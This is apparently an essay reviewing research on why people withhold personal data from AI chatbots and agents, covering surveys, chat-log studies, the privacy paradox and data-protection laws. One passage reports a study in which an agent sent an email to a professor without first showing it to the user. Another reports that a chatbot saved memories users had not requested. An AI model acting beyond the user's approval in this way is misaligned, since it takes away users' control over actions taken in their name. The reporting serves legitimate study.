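A company can use data in ways a customer dislikes without breaking any rule. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* distinguishes between others seeing a person's data and others using or trading it as an asset. Someone might not mind an AI company holding her questions about divorce, but object if the company sold them to an advertiser.

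*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) estimated how much people would pay to avoid some of these uses. The 1,999 American AI users surveyed chose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and only $2.97 to keep the company from training its AI on what they wrote. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review and $4.35 to avoid training.

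This suggests that people mind having a person read their words much more than having those words reused to train a model. It doesn't show why. A human reviewer might recognise the user or pass on a secret, but people may also dislike being read by a stranger even if the stranger does nothing with what they read. The estimates exclude every choice in which someone rejected both subscriptions, so they provide little information about people who would refuse on any terms.

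Distrust of the provider is hard to separate from worry about later use, because people often judge what a company will do with their data by what they think of the company. *PrivWeb* (2025) reports interviews with users of web agents, which operate a browser for their user. The interviewees worried that companies might reuse their data, but they hadn't read the privacy policies. Their distrust came from social media, their opinion of the companies and their own experience with the agents.

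The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 59% of American adults did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly. Distrust alone can't explain why someone would tell a company's chatbot her symptoms but withhold her card number, because it gives her reason to withhold both. A better test of whether distrust matters would offer people identical terms from different recipients. Tran and colleagues came close by comparing a hospital with an insurer, but the result was inconclusive.

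### Doubt about what the AI will do

Some refusals have little to do with privacy. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Beforehand, 15 of the students were concerned about security and unintended actions, 14 about the privacy of their files or accounts, and 13 about accuracy. The students then gave the agent five tasks, such as finding a payment deadline in a folder, comparing internship offers, and writing and sending an email to a professor.

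Students trusted the agent least with the email task, rating their trust at 3.10 out of 5, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. They rated their wish for it to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without first showing it to them, and one said it should have stopped for a review even after being told to send the message.

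Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which means regretting that the agent acted at all, even if it acted well. They argue that the students objected because the agent lacked permission, not because of the quality of its work. Quality may have played some part, because students also rated the email the least successful task (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the rest). But it probably doesn't explain why students wanted to approve the email, because the schedule the agent planned had the next lowest success rating, and students wanted to approve it no more than the most successful tasks.

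These students, then, objected mainly to the agent's authority to act. A confirmation button would meet their objection, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't want the agent to read her email at all. None of the students ruled out using the agent again, although 18 considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot.

The study provides less evidence about privacy, because the researchers had filled the folders with invented documents. Even so, several students were uneasy that the agent had read unrelated financial papers while looking for the payment deadline. Wu and colleagues found that people refuse far more often when a task doesn't need the data, which suggests that this reaction is common. An unnecessary request may also add to people's distrust of whoever is asking.

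Doubts about an AI's usefulness also seem separate from doubts about privacy. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how far agents personalised their help and how freely they acted. Personalisation changed people's trust in the agent and willingness to use it partly by changing how useful it seemed, but it did not affect their privacy concern in this way. If that holds more widely, a company that makes its agent more useful may win over people who doubted the agent's abilities without reassuring those who worry about their data.

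### Privacy for its own sake

Economists have usually treated privacy as a means to an end. A reckless driver, for example, refuses an insurer's tracking device because it would raise his premium. But a careful driver might refuse it too, because he dislikes being watched. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) calls the reckless driver's preference instrumental, because it comes from the expected consequences of disclosure, and the careful driver's intrinsic, because he values privacy in itself. Someone with a strong intrinsic preference dislikes being observed "even if nothing bad follows" (*Understanding Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations in Online Advertising*, 2024).

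In Lin's model, a person shares an item when

*payment > intrinsic cost + expected loss from what the item reveals*

Some people can expect to gain from sharing their data. A careful driver, for example, would get a lower premium if he let his insurer's device monitor his driving. If he still refuses, he must value privacy for its own sake more than the saving.

#### How Lin measured the two

What people refuse to reveal is hard to study because the researcher usually can't see it. Lin addressed this with a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, people took what looked like an ordinary market research survey about smartwatches, which also asked about their income, age, children and other personal details. They could decline to answer any of the personal questions. In the second stage, they were told that a smartwatch maker (actually fictitious) wanted their answers, and they chose which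 ones to share. Lin already had the answers, and so knew what people were withholding. The final sample contained 2,583 people.

In one group, each item a person shared raised the chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, whatever the item revealed, so Lin took any reluctance in this group as intrinsic. In the other group, the chance also depended on the answers, and was higher for people with high incomes or plans to buy a digital device and lower for everyone else. The difference between the groups measured the instrumental preference.

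Among people in the first group who had to opt in to sharing, payment made a large difference:

| Item | Shared without payment | Shared for about 33 cents | Average price Lin estimated for the intrinsic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 70% | $0.14 |
| Income | 36% | 56% | $1.87 |
| Children | 29% | 53% | $2.37 |

People differed widely in how much they valued their privacy. The estimated price of a full set of answers averaged $10.34 but rose to $29.72 for those who valued their privacy most.

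The instrumental preference was clear for purchase plans. When the reward depended on the answers, people who intended to buy a device became more willing to share their plans, and people who didn't became less willing. Willingness to share income showed no clear change. Wealthier people had more to gain by sharing it, but they also tended to value privacy more for its own sake, which made them less willing.

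Lin also concludes that people judged the consequences of sharing accurately on average, but the estimates behind this are imprecise. Moving up one level of income or purchase intent was worth two percentage points in the lottery, and Lin estimates that people acted as if it were worth 2.12 points for income and 1.94 for purchase intent. The 95% intervals ran from 0.11 to 3.99 and from 0.38 to 3.76, so people may have almost ignored the consequences or overestimated them by a factor of about two. The rules were also explicit, which they rarely are when someone gives data to an AI.

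The intrinsic prices may also reflect other reasons. Lin chose an unfamiliar company and a stated purpose so that people would have no later consequences to fear, but some may still have expected junk mail. Many participants called the request for information about their children "irrelevant" or "improper", so the price for that information, the highest in the experiment, may partly reflect that the request seemed unnecessary.

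#### Why only fear of consequences can be checked

An instrumental refusal contains a prediction. If someone withholds her card number because she expects a thief to take hundreds of dollars that she will never get back, records of fraud and refunds can show whether that is likely. The answer may differ between a card number and a phone number, or between one country's banks and another's.

An intrinsic refusal does not depend on a prediction of harm. Records of breaches cannot show that a person is wrong to dislike a stranger reading her diary. She can still be wrong about whether anyone will read it or whether a company already has a copy. Researchers can estimate the chance of exposure in the formula for expected harm, but only she can say how large the loss would be.

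Still, not every claim to value privacy for its own sake deserves the same weight. People who make this claim may be expressing a fear they haven't put into words, and a small payment changed many minds in Lin's experiment. But the items in that experiment were mild, and a price of $2.37 for details about one's children is little evidence of how much people would want for their therapy notes.

Some refusals aren't specific to AI. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) asked one group of knowledge workers which of their materials they would share with an AI system, and another group which they would share with other people. Five participants in the AI group (16.7%) and six in the human group (19.4%) said that conversations were unsuitable, for example because they contained personal feelings or feedback about an employee. The groups are too small to show that the rates are equal, but the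 results suggest that at least some people who withhold a conversation from an AI would also withhold it from a colleague.

### Whether privacy concern predicts what people delegate

If privacy were the main reason people refuse, those most worried about it should hand over the least. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 tasks, from finding recipes to getting support in emotional distress, with five in each of nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, making 2,601 judgments in all.

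For each task, people rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, from none (0) to all (4). They also rated their trust in the AI agent and their concern that it would share their data or infer sensitive things about them. They wanted the AI to do none of the task in 16.0% of judgments and all of it in 15.0%. Travel had the highest average (2.40) and mental health the lowest.

| Area | Privacy concern (1 to 5) | How much the AI should do (0 to 4) | Wanted it to do none |
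|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health and emotional support | 3.32 | 1.51 | 31.8% |
| Personal finance | 3.32 | 2.07 | 18.7% |
| Creative work | 2.46 | 1.93 | 18.3% |
| Learning | 2.34 | 2.26 | 9.7% |

These four areas show that privacy concern doesn't predict well how much people want to delegate to AI. People were equally concerned about privacy in mental health and finance, but wanted the AI to do much more of the finance work. They were far less concerned about creative work than about finance, yet kept slightly more of the creative work for themselves.

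Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor related to delegation, holding the others constant. Each extra point of trust was associated with wanting the AI to do 0.473 of a point more. Each extra point of privacy concern was associated with wanting it to do 0.003 of a point more, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043. Even at the bottom of that interval, an extremely concerned person would delegate only about 0.14 of a point less than someone with no concern. The gap between no trust and complete trust is 1.9 points.

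People also delegated more if they had used AI for the task before (0.164) or expected to save money (0.074 per point). They delegated less if they feared that life would become less exciting or fulfilling (−0.077 per point). This last result suggests a seventh reason, that people enjoy doing some things themselves.

#### Why privacy may still matter

Privacy concerns may make people refuse by lowering their trust. Suppose a woman distrusts an agent because she believes it will leak her journal. The model controls for trust, so among people who trust the agent as little as she does, her fear of a leak may make no further difference, even though it is the reason she refuses. The model also controls for how far people want the AI to take the lead in a team. This is so close to the outcome that controlling for it may hide some of the effect of privacy too.

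There is some evidence that privacy affects people's choices partly through trust. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of people's use of AI for emotional support, found that privacy affected use indirectly, through trust and perceived benefits. The effect was 0.235 on a standardised scale, about as large as that of personalisation. But such models are built on the assumption that privacy shapes trust, and people who already trust a chatbot may rate its privacy higher. In *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026), privacy concern averaged 5.61 out of 7 but had no significant link to trust or any other variable in the model. Privacy probably has some of its effect through trust in Wheeler and colleagues' study, but the published results don't show how much.

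Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a task an AI should do, which differs from asking what data people would refuse to share. A person may want an AI to do all her budgeting but refuse to give it her bank password. Their statistical model also adjusts for the area of life, so it leaves out any effect that privacy has on differences between areas, such as the reluctance to delegate mental health.

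Finally, the participants all used AI already, so the study excluded anyone whose privacy concerns had kept them away from it altogether. About 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and 54% used a chatbot or similar tool at least daily.

#### The missing counts

Wheeler and colleagues did ask directly why people rejected automation. Whenever someone wanted the AI to do none or only a little of a task, the survey offered eight reasons:

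- the consequences of a mistake would be too serious
- they wanted more human judgment or oversight
- they were concerned about how their personal data would be used
- they weren't comfortable sharing the required information
- the task needed human understanding or empathy
- the task felt too personal
- they enjoyed doing it themselves
- automation wouldn't bring much benefit

About a third of the judgments, or nearly 900, led to this question. The paper doesn't report how often people chose each reason, so we can't tell how common privacy was compared with the other objections. The list has no option for distrust of the company. The researchers separately asked people whether the agent would put the provider's business goals over the user's needs, but left this question out of their model.

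As a partial substitute, Zou reports the most common reason people decline to use AI for each kind of task. Concern about data use ranked first only for personal advice. The top reason was distrust for companionship, a preference for doing it oneself for creative work, and cost for coding, work and factual questions.

### People who stay away from chatbots

Privacy looks more important among people who don't use chatbots. In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 51% said they never used one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don’t people use chatbots?*). Pew asked these non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots.

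| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Among non-users, 83% cited a lack of interest as a major or minor reason and 79% cited concern about their personal information, so at least 62% gave both reasons. The survey can't show which one keeps them away. People with no use for a chatbot can object to it on privacy grounds without giving anything up, while distrust may have kept others from finding out whether one would be useful.

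The wording also doesn't specify the kind of privacy concern. "How their personal information will be used" suggests later use by the company, but respondents may also have been thinking of hackers or of anyone knowing private things about them.

More than half of non-users call privacy concern a major reason for staying away, yet Wheeler and colleagues found that it didn't predict delegation among experienced users. One likely explanation is that the people with the strongest objections never become users. Age could also explain some of the difference, since 77% of Americans aged 65 or over never use a chatbot, compared with 34% of those under 30.

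Offering non-users a chatbot that runs entirely on their own computer would help show whether privacy concerns keep them away, because their words would never reach a company. Those who still declined would probably have another reason, and for many it may be a lack of interest. In a Pew survey, 67% of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to.

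## What people share in practice

People's stated refusals roughly predict which kinds of data appear in chats, but they poorly predict what any one person will share. Passwords and identity numbers, which people guard most closely, are uncommon in chat logs. Health, money and family come up far more often, though many people call them sensitive too. This comparison is between different groups of people, because the researchers who read the logs didn't ask the same users what they would refuse to share.

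### What chat logs contain

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The participants requested their data from OpenAI and then donated it, so they had written most of their messages with no researcher in mind. They were heavy users, since the study required at least 100 conversations, and they knew what their histories contained when they agreed to donate them.

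GPT-4o, a language model, searched the messages for personal data, and its labels were right 79% of the time on a sample that people checked. It found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The most common types were location (12.9%), family and friends (12.8%), health (11.7%), business or projects (11.5%), and personal views and feelings (10.7%). The paper describes these as percentages of all turns, but they add up to almost 60%, well above 22%, so they are more likely percentages of the turns that contained personal data. If so, about 3% of all turns mentioned a location.

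People disclosed more when the task called for it. More than half of the conversations about job searches, drafting emails, health and mental health included personal data. Participants disclosed personal data in over 35% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, and in 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. Early in the period, 60% to 70% of participants disclosed personal data, and the share later passed 90%. This may show growing trust, but people who use a chatbot more also have more chances to mention something personal.

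*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyzes 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The paper's model flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. The last column below is each category's share multiplied by 34.5%.

| Kind of information | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages |
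|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Physical health and diagnoses | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Personal identifiers | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |

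Credentials and identifiers are among the least common types of data in the flagged messages, as the surveys would predict. Still, 1.9% of those messages, or about 8,000, contain account credentials. Some of these may be dummy passwords in program code, and a few careless users could account for many of the rest. The low rates also don't prove that people are refusing to share this data.

The totals are less certain than the ranking. According to the paper, the model was instructed to flag statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, but most of what it flagged was about something else. It may have applied the instruction loosely and missed other disclosures. Software had also removed many names, places and phone numbers before the analysis, which could have hidden some identifiers.

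Most of Tran and colleagues' survey participants called their location over time highly sensitive, yet location is among the most common disclosures in both sets of logs. This is probably because someone who asks for a dentist in Lagos reveals one place, whereas her location over time shows where she sleeps, works and worships.

Users don't seem to become more guarded with experience. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the typical user had disclosed something within the first 14% of their messages, and the first half of a user's history contained 52% of its disclosures on average. If people learned to hold back, the first half would contain a much larger share.

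People also reveal things without stating them. Zaman and Garimella removed the flagged messages and asked a model to infer each user's country, gender and age group from the rest. It correctly identified 95% of the Indian users and 81% of the Brazilians, but it misclassified half of the women as men and didn't identify anyone over 45 as being that old. A woman who never mentions her gender may therefore reveal it anyway, or a company may treat her as a man.

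#### How much of it is about health

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked for health data in the histories of 1,057 of the same donors and found it in about 21% of 179,057 conversations. This rate is much higher than the table suggests, partly because they defined health data more broadly. About 40% of these conversations counted mainly because the user gave an age, gender or occupation as background to a health or fitness question. Another quarter were about diet, exercise, sleep or supplements.

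Only 16% of the health conversations, or 3.4% of all conversations, were mainly about symptoms. A further 8% were about mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections or drug use. Direct clinical identifiers, such as patient numbers, appeared in 632 conversations. People do tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, but saying that "a fifth of conversations contain health data" makes this sound more common than it is.

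#### Earlier studies of public chats

The first studies relied on chats that were already public. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, used conversations that people had shared through a browser extension between December 2022 and March 2023. They found identifying information in 106 of 200 conversations (53%), but they had oversampled conversations likely to be sensitive, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often people disclose such information.

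*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) sorted 5,000 conversations from WildChat by task and sensitive topic. WildChat is a public collection of a million chats with a chatbot that told users it would share their conversations and got their consent. Some users still disclosed identifying details about themselves and other people, which suggests that a notice doesn't stop everyone. But Karnam and colleagues point out that users may have written differently because they knew they had an audience. Most users also had only one conversation in the collection, so it provides little evidence of what a person shares over months.

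### Secrets kept from other people

For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) asked 1,000 American adults who used AI for emotional or social purposes, "Do you ever tell AI things that you would NOT tell other people?" and 39% said yes. This group made up 27% of their wider sample, so if nobody outside it told AI such things, the figure for all adults would be about 11% (0.27 × 0.39). The true figure is probably higher, because someone who uses AI only for practical help might still ask it about an embarrassing rash.

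Only 31% of the 1,000 people trusted "completely" or "quite a lot" that their conversations were private, while 22% didn't trust this at all. Among the heaviest users, 47% were that trusting and 53% shared secrets, compared with 8% and 14% of the lightest users. Trust may encourage people to confide, or confiding for months without any visible harm may make them more trusting.

The Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center published a selection of what these people said they shared. Many answers mentioned health, sex, relationships or money, and many people said they liked not being judged. Other answers were trivial, such as recipes for dishes the respondent pretends to be good at making, so answering yes to the question doesn't always mean someone shared a serious secret. One person told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hid them from a therapist for fear of being forced into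 hospital. Several people refused to tell the pollsters what they had told the AI.

These people had reasons to treat a chatbot differently from a person they knew. A friend might gossip and a therapist might intervene, but the company that runs the chatbot seems distant. This fits the theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends partly on who receives the information. Telling a chatbot a secret therefore doesn't show that someone is indifferent to privacy, since they may be keeping the secret from the people who matter most to them.

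DuckDuckGo, which offers private search and an anonymous AI chat service, reports a similar figure in *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026). It surveyed 1,944 American adults from an online panel in June 2026 and did not weight the results. Among those who used AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The share was 56% among self-described AI enthusiasts.

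DuckDuckGo's announcement doesn't give the exact question, and it describes the result inconsistently. In one place it refers to things people withhold from someone such as a parent or a colleague, which is ordinary, and in another to things they have "never shared with another person", which is a much stronger claim. The 32% supports only the weaker one. DuckDuckGo also benefits if people worry about other chatbots, so Rainie and Husser's figure is the better one to use, but only for the people they asked.

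### Whether worry predicts sharing

In *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people, mostly in Britain, the rest of Europe and South Africa. They asked users how often they shared each of 20 kinds of data with chatbots when it was relevant, and how worried they would be if a chatbot service had access to it. The table shows some answers from the 138 people who used only online services such as ChatGPT.

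| Kind of data | Never shared it | At least moderately worried |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and habits | 25.4% | 32.6% |
| Job and education | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Physical health | 39.1% | 49.3% |
| Political views | 52.2% | 34.7% |
| Mental health | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| Wealth | 61.6% | 73.9% |
| Religion | 62.3% | 18.9% |

For most of these, the more a type of data worried people, the fewer had shared it. Account credentials also fit this pattern, since 92% had never shared them. Religion is the clearest exception, as 62% had never mentioned it to a chatbot, but the same share were "not at all worried" about it. They probably had no reason to bring it up, so people who have never shared something may not object to sharing it.

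The pattern is weaker between groups of people. Another 122 participants used online chatbots and also ran a model on their own computer, which half of them did partly for privacy. They were about as worried as the participants who used only online services, but they shared more with those services. For example, 20% had never discussed their mental health, compared with 54% of the online-only group. They also used chatbots more often and for more purposes, so they had more occasions to share.

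How worried people say they are also depends on how specific the question is. About 65% of those who used only online services were at most slightly worried about a chatbot having access to their political views, but only 20% would be very or extremely comfortable giving it a list of their votes and the causes they had supported. Someone who shares a political opinion but refuses to give the list may simply have understood the second request better.

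#### Predicting one person's answers

If general attitudes determined what people share, their choices should be easy to predict from those attitudes. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well AI models could do this, using 1,000 people from five published surveys, including those by Wu et al., Tran et al. and Zufferey et al. Nine models received some of each person's answers about attitudes to privacy, experience with AI and, where available, demographics. They then predicted the person's answers to seven to ten questions about sharing data.

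The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time when given a person's attitudes and experience, compared with 36.3% when given no information about the person. Attitudes alone often helped less than experience alone. The models were least accurate for people with a lot of AI experience, perhaps because they overestimated how willing these people were to share.

This is weak evidence that people are inconsistent. On most questions, a model got no credit for predicting "often" when the person had answered "usually", and it had only a few facts about each person. Someone who knew the person well might have done much better. The "behaviour" also consisted of survey answers, some about imagined situations, so the test couldn't show a gap between what people said and what they did. It does show that a few general questions about privacy are a poor guide to what someone will allow in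 a particular case.

### The privacy paradox

Many people conclude from findings like these that users' concern about privacy is mostly talk. The argument runs as follows:

1. People say they care about keeping certain data private.
2. They share that data anyway.
3. What people do is better evidence of what they value than what they say.
4. So they don't really care, or care very little.

Support for the first premise depends partly on how the question is asked. Pew listed privacy among possible reasons for not using chatbots, and 54% of American non-users called it a major reason. When Zufferey and colleagues asked 103 non-users to explain in their own words, 65% said they had no need or opportunity, and only 10% mentioned a lack of trust. The samples came from different countries, but naming a concern probably leads more people to say they have it.

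The second premise is true only if "that data" means the same data people said they worried about. People say they worry about having their location tracked over time and then mention a city, or say they worry about health data and then give their age in a question about exercise. Peng and colleagues found the same mismatch in many earlier studies. Still, some users do share information they call sensitive, such as symptoms, debts and details of a failing marriage.

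Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people's behaviour reflects decisions about risk in particular settings, whereas their stated concern is about privacy in general, so one can't infer how much they value privacy overall from a particular choice. A woman who asks ChatGPT about a lump has decided that an answer tonight is worth the risk of telling this company about the lump, without deciding that her employer may know or that the company may sell the information.

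Karnam and colleagues' logs support one defense of the argument, which is that people make this choice hundreds of times, on many subjects. Repeated choices suggest that these users don't much mind telling ChatGPT such things, but only if they understood what they were agreeing to and had a real alternative. The choices reveal little about how users value privacy elsewhere, because they all involve the same recipient.

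#### Why people share what they worry about

Resigned people share because they think refusing would achieve nothing. DuckDuckGo describes the common belief that "it's too late, my information is already out there". People who believe this may still care a great deal about privacy. But resignation can't be the whole explanation, because people who had given up entirely would have no reason to withhold their passwords. It is a more plausible reason for sharing facts that many companies already have, such as a home address.

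Others may share because they don't know what happens to their chats. In DuckDuckGo's poll, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement could demand them. Zufferey and colleagues asked users what would make them stop using chatbots, and 53% gave a privacy reason. Some named things that can already happen, such as the service storing their data. Those users may have been wrong about what the services do, or, after a long survey about privacy, they may have overstated how willing they were to stop.

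The immediate benefit of sharing best explains the pattern in the logs. A chatbot can improve a job application within seconds, but only if the applicant shares their work history. Any harm may come years later or not at all. This would explain why people disclose so much about work and so few passwords, which rarely improve an answer, but it doesn't show whether they choose well.

### Symptoms in a chat, but no medical record

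A man might tell a chatbot that he has had chest pains for a week but refuse to connect his medical record. According to the privacy-paradox argument, his refusal makes no sense, because by describing his symptoms he has shown that he doesn't mind the company having his health data.

But the two disclosures are very different. Describing the pain reveals a single fact, and he can leave out his name. Connecting his medical record would give the AI ongoing access to perhaps twenty years of diagnoses, prescriptions and notes, including things he has forgotten, things his doctor wrote about his family, and whatever his doctor adds next month. It may also add little if the chatbot has already told him to see a doctor at once. He can reasonably describe the pain and refuse to connect the record, just as Tran and colleagues' participants were far more willing to share their chatbot history than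 their mailbox.

The distinction is weaker if the chatbot builds its own record from what he types. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory, which carries facts into later conversations. For 95% of the entries, they found no request to save anything in the user's preceding message. Users could delete entries or turn memory off, but many may not have known what the memory contained. ChatGPT can also record a passing complaint as a lasting trait, for example by writing that the user "experiences" a cough.

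How often symptoms are saved as memories is harder to say. About 9,200 of the conversations Zaman and Hoque studied were mainly about symptoms or stigmatised conditions, but only 260 memory entries were mainly about these topics, roughly three for every hundred such conversations. Some users had no saved memories, and entries in other categories may also have mentioned an illness. These figures come from an older version of the memory feature. OpenAI's newer version learns from many conversations in the background, which could make such records more complete.

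Even so, a chatbot's memory of his chats contains only what the man typed and what the system inferred from it, so it would usually reveal much less than his medical record. He is being consistent if he refuses to connect the record because it contains too much, though he should also check what the chatbot remembers. Wanting to keep the company from knowing about his heart is not a good reason to refuse, because he has already disclosed that in his chats.

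One could find out his reason by asking whether he would share a single page about his last heart examination, with his name removed and no further access. If he agrees, he was objecting to ongoing access. If he refuses but types out everything on the page, he probably has some other reason, such as thinking that a leaked official document would harm him more than his own description would. If he has no such reason, his choices really are inconsistent.

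## How the law sorts personal data, and whether the categories hold

The man who described his chest pains but withheld his medical record treated the two differently, but the EU's GDPR classes both as health data, and a company needs a special justification to process either. It needs no such justification for his bank statements, which many people guard at least as closely. Lawmakers and people who refuse to share data both separate sensitive data from ordinary data, but they disagree about what belongs in each category. Software that infers one fact from another now threatens all of these distinctions.

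### Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 names the data that get this stricter protection, which lawyers call special-category data. The list is closed, so only the EU's legislators can add to it. The Irish regulator gives a plain version in the Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data*. The list covers data about:

- a person's race or ethnicity
- their politics
- their religion or philosophical convictions
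- whether they belong to a trade union
- their genes, and their biometrics when someone uses these to recognise them individually
- their health
- their sex life or sexual orientation

The legal text, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, bans processing all of these, with exceptions. The summary in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists ten exceptions, including explicit consent, vital interests, health care, legal claims, research, and data the person has manifestly made public.

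For ordinary personal data, a company can choose among six legal grounds. For example, it may need the data to carry out a contract with the user, or it may have a "legitimate interest" that the user's interests don't outweigh. Neither is among the exceptions in Article 9. A hospital can rely on the exception for health care, but a company that runs a general chatbot will usually need explicit consent to process what users tell it about their health.

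Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Explicit consent also requires an express statement, such as a ticked box beside a sentence that names the data and the purpose. A woman who types "I've had a rash since Monday" has clearly chosen to tell the chatbot, but she hasn't stated that the company may store her health data or train a model on them.

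The GDPR's list of special categories doesn't include financial data, location or the content of messages. A company that uses these still needs a legal ground, must keep the data secure and can collect no more than it needs, but it doesn't have to qualify for an exception to a ban.

The reasons for this are largely historical. A 1981 Council of Europe treaty, Convention 108, had already singled out data on race, politics, religion, health, sexual life and criminal convictions. Governments and employers have persecuted people or shut them out over these facts, whereas a thief with a card number usually just wants money. Article 9 was never meant to prevent the fraud that someone fears when she refuses to share her card number.

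### Two American lists

California's privacy law has a longer list of "sensitive personal information". It includes Social Security, driving licence and passport numbers, account logins, and card numbers combined with the codes that give access to an account. It also covers location within a radius of 1,850 feet, immigration status, and most of what Article 9 covers, though not political opinions.

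The contents of mail, email and text messages are on the list too, unless the business is the intended recipient. This exception happens to distinguish between sharing something with a company and giving it ongoing access. A company is arguably the intended recipient of what a user writes to its chatbot, but if she connects her mailbox, it can also read her sister's emails to her, which were not meant for the company.

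Data on California's list gets weaker protection than data on the EU's. A business must tell people that it collects the data, but it doesn't need their consent in advance. People can order the business to limit its use of the data to certain purposes, such as providing the service they asked for, unless it collects the data without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. Since January 2026, businesses that process sensitive information have also had to assess the risks.

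Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, has a shorter list of sensitive data and much stricter rules. A company may collect or process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested, and it may not sell the data at all. Consent doesn't override either rule. The list includes health data, precise location, religious beliefs, immigration status, and genetic and biometric data, but not account details or identity numbers.

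The next table compares the three lists with the ratings that Tran and colleagues collected from American ChatGPT users. The users rated "location over time", while the statutes refer to precise location.

| Kind of data | Users who called it "highly sensitive" | GDPR Article 9 | California | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 98% | No | Yes | No |
| Health | 68% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
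| Content of text messages | 68% | No | Yes | No |
| Location | 65% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Political views | 3% | Yes | No | No |

California's list matches these ratings best, and health is the only item on which all three laws match them. Article 9 protects political views, which almost none of the users called highly sensitive, and omits the Social Security number, which nearly all of them did. Europeans might answer differently, and people who have never lived under a government that punished opinions may underrate the danger of revealing theirs. Still, people can't assume that the law most strictly protects the data they most want to withhold.

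### Solove's objection to lists

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argues that lawmakers should give up on sensitive categories altogether. He calls the lists arbitrary and their borders blurry, but his most serious objection concerns inference:

1. Data that are on no list can reveal facts that are.
2. Software can now work out such facts cheaply, for very large numbers of people.
3. A law that guards only the listed data leaves these inferences open. A law that also guards any data from which someone could infer a listed fact ends up guarding nearly everything.
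4. So a list either protects little or no longer separates sensitive data from the rest.

Solove thinks the law should focus on how a company uses data and how much harm that use causes or risks. A grocery list that is harmless when a shop uses it to make a delivery may be harmful when an insurer uses it to set a premium.

Good evidence for the first premise existed long before chatbots. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published a study of the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time. It did about as well at telling Democrats from Republicans (85%) and Christians from Muslims (82%). Article 9 lists sexual orientation, political opinions and religious beliefs, but not "likes" for bands or brands.

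#### How well language models infer personal facts

The best-known test of whether language models can infer personal data is *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight kinds of personal detail, such as age, income and place of birth. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. The researchers estimated that using people for the same work would cost 100 times as much and take 240 times as long, which supports the claim that inference is now cheap.

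Human readers had worked out the correct answers from the same users' comments, so the test mostly covered facts that a careful reader could find. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 could infer the income of a randomly chosen Reddit user. Article 9 lists none of the eight attributes, though place of birth is close to ethnic origin, which it does list.

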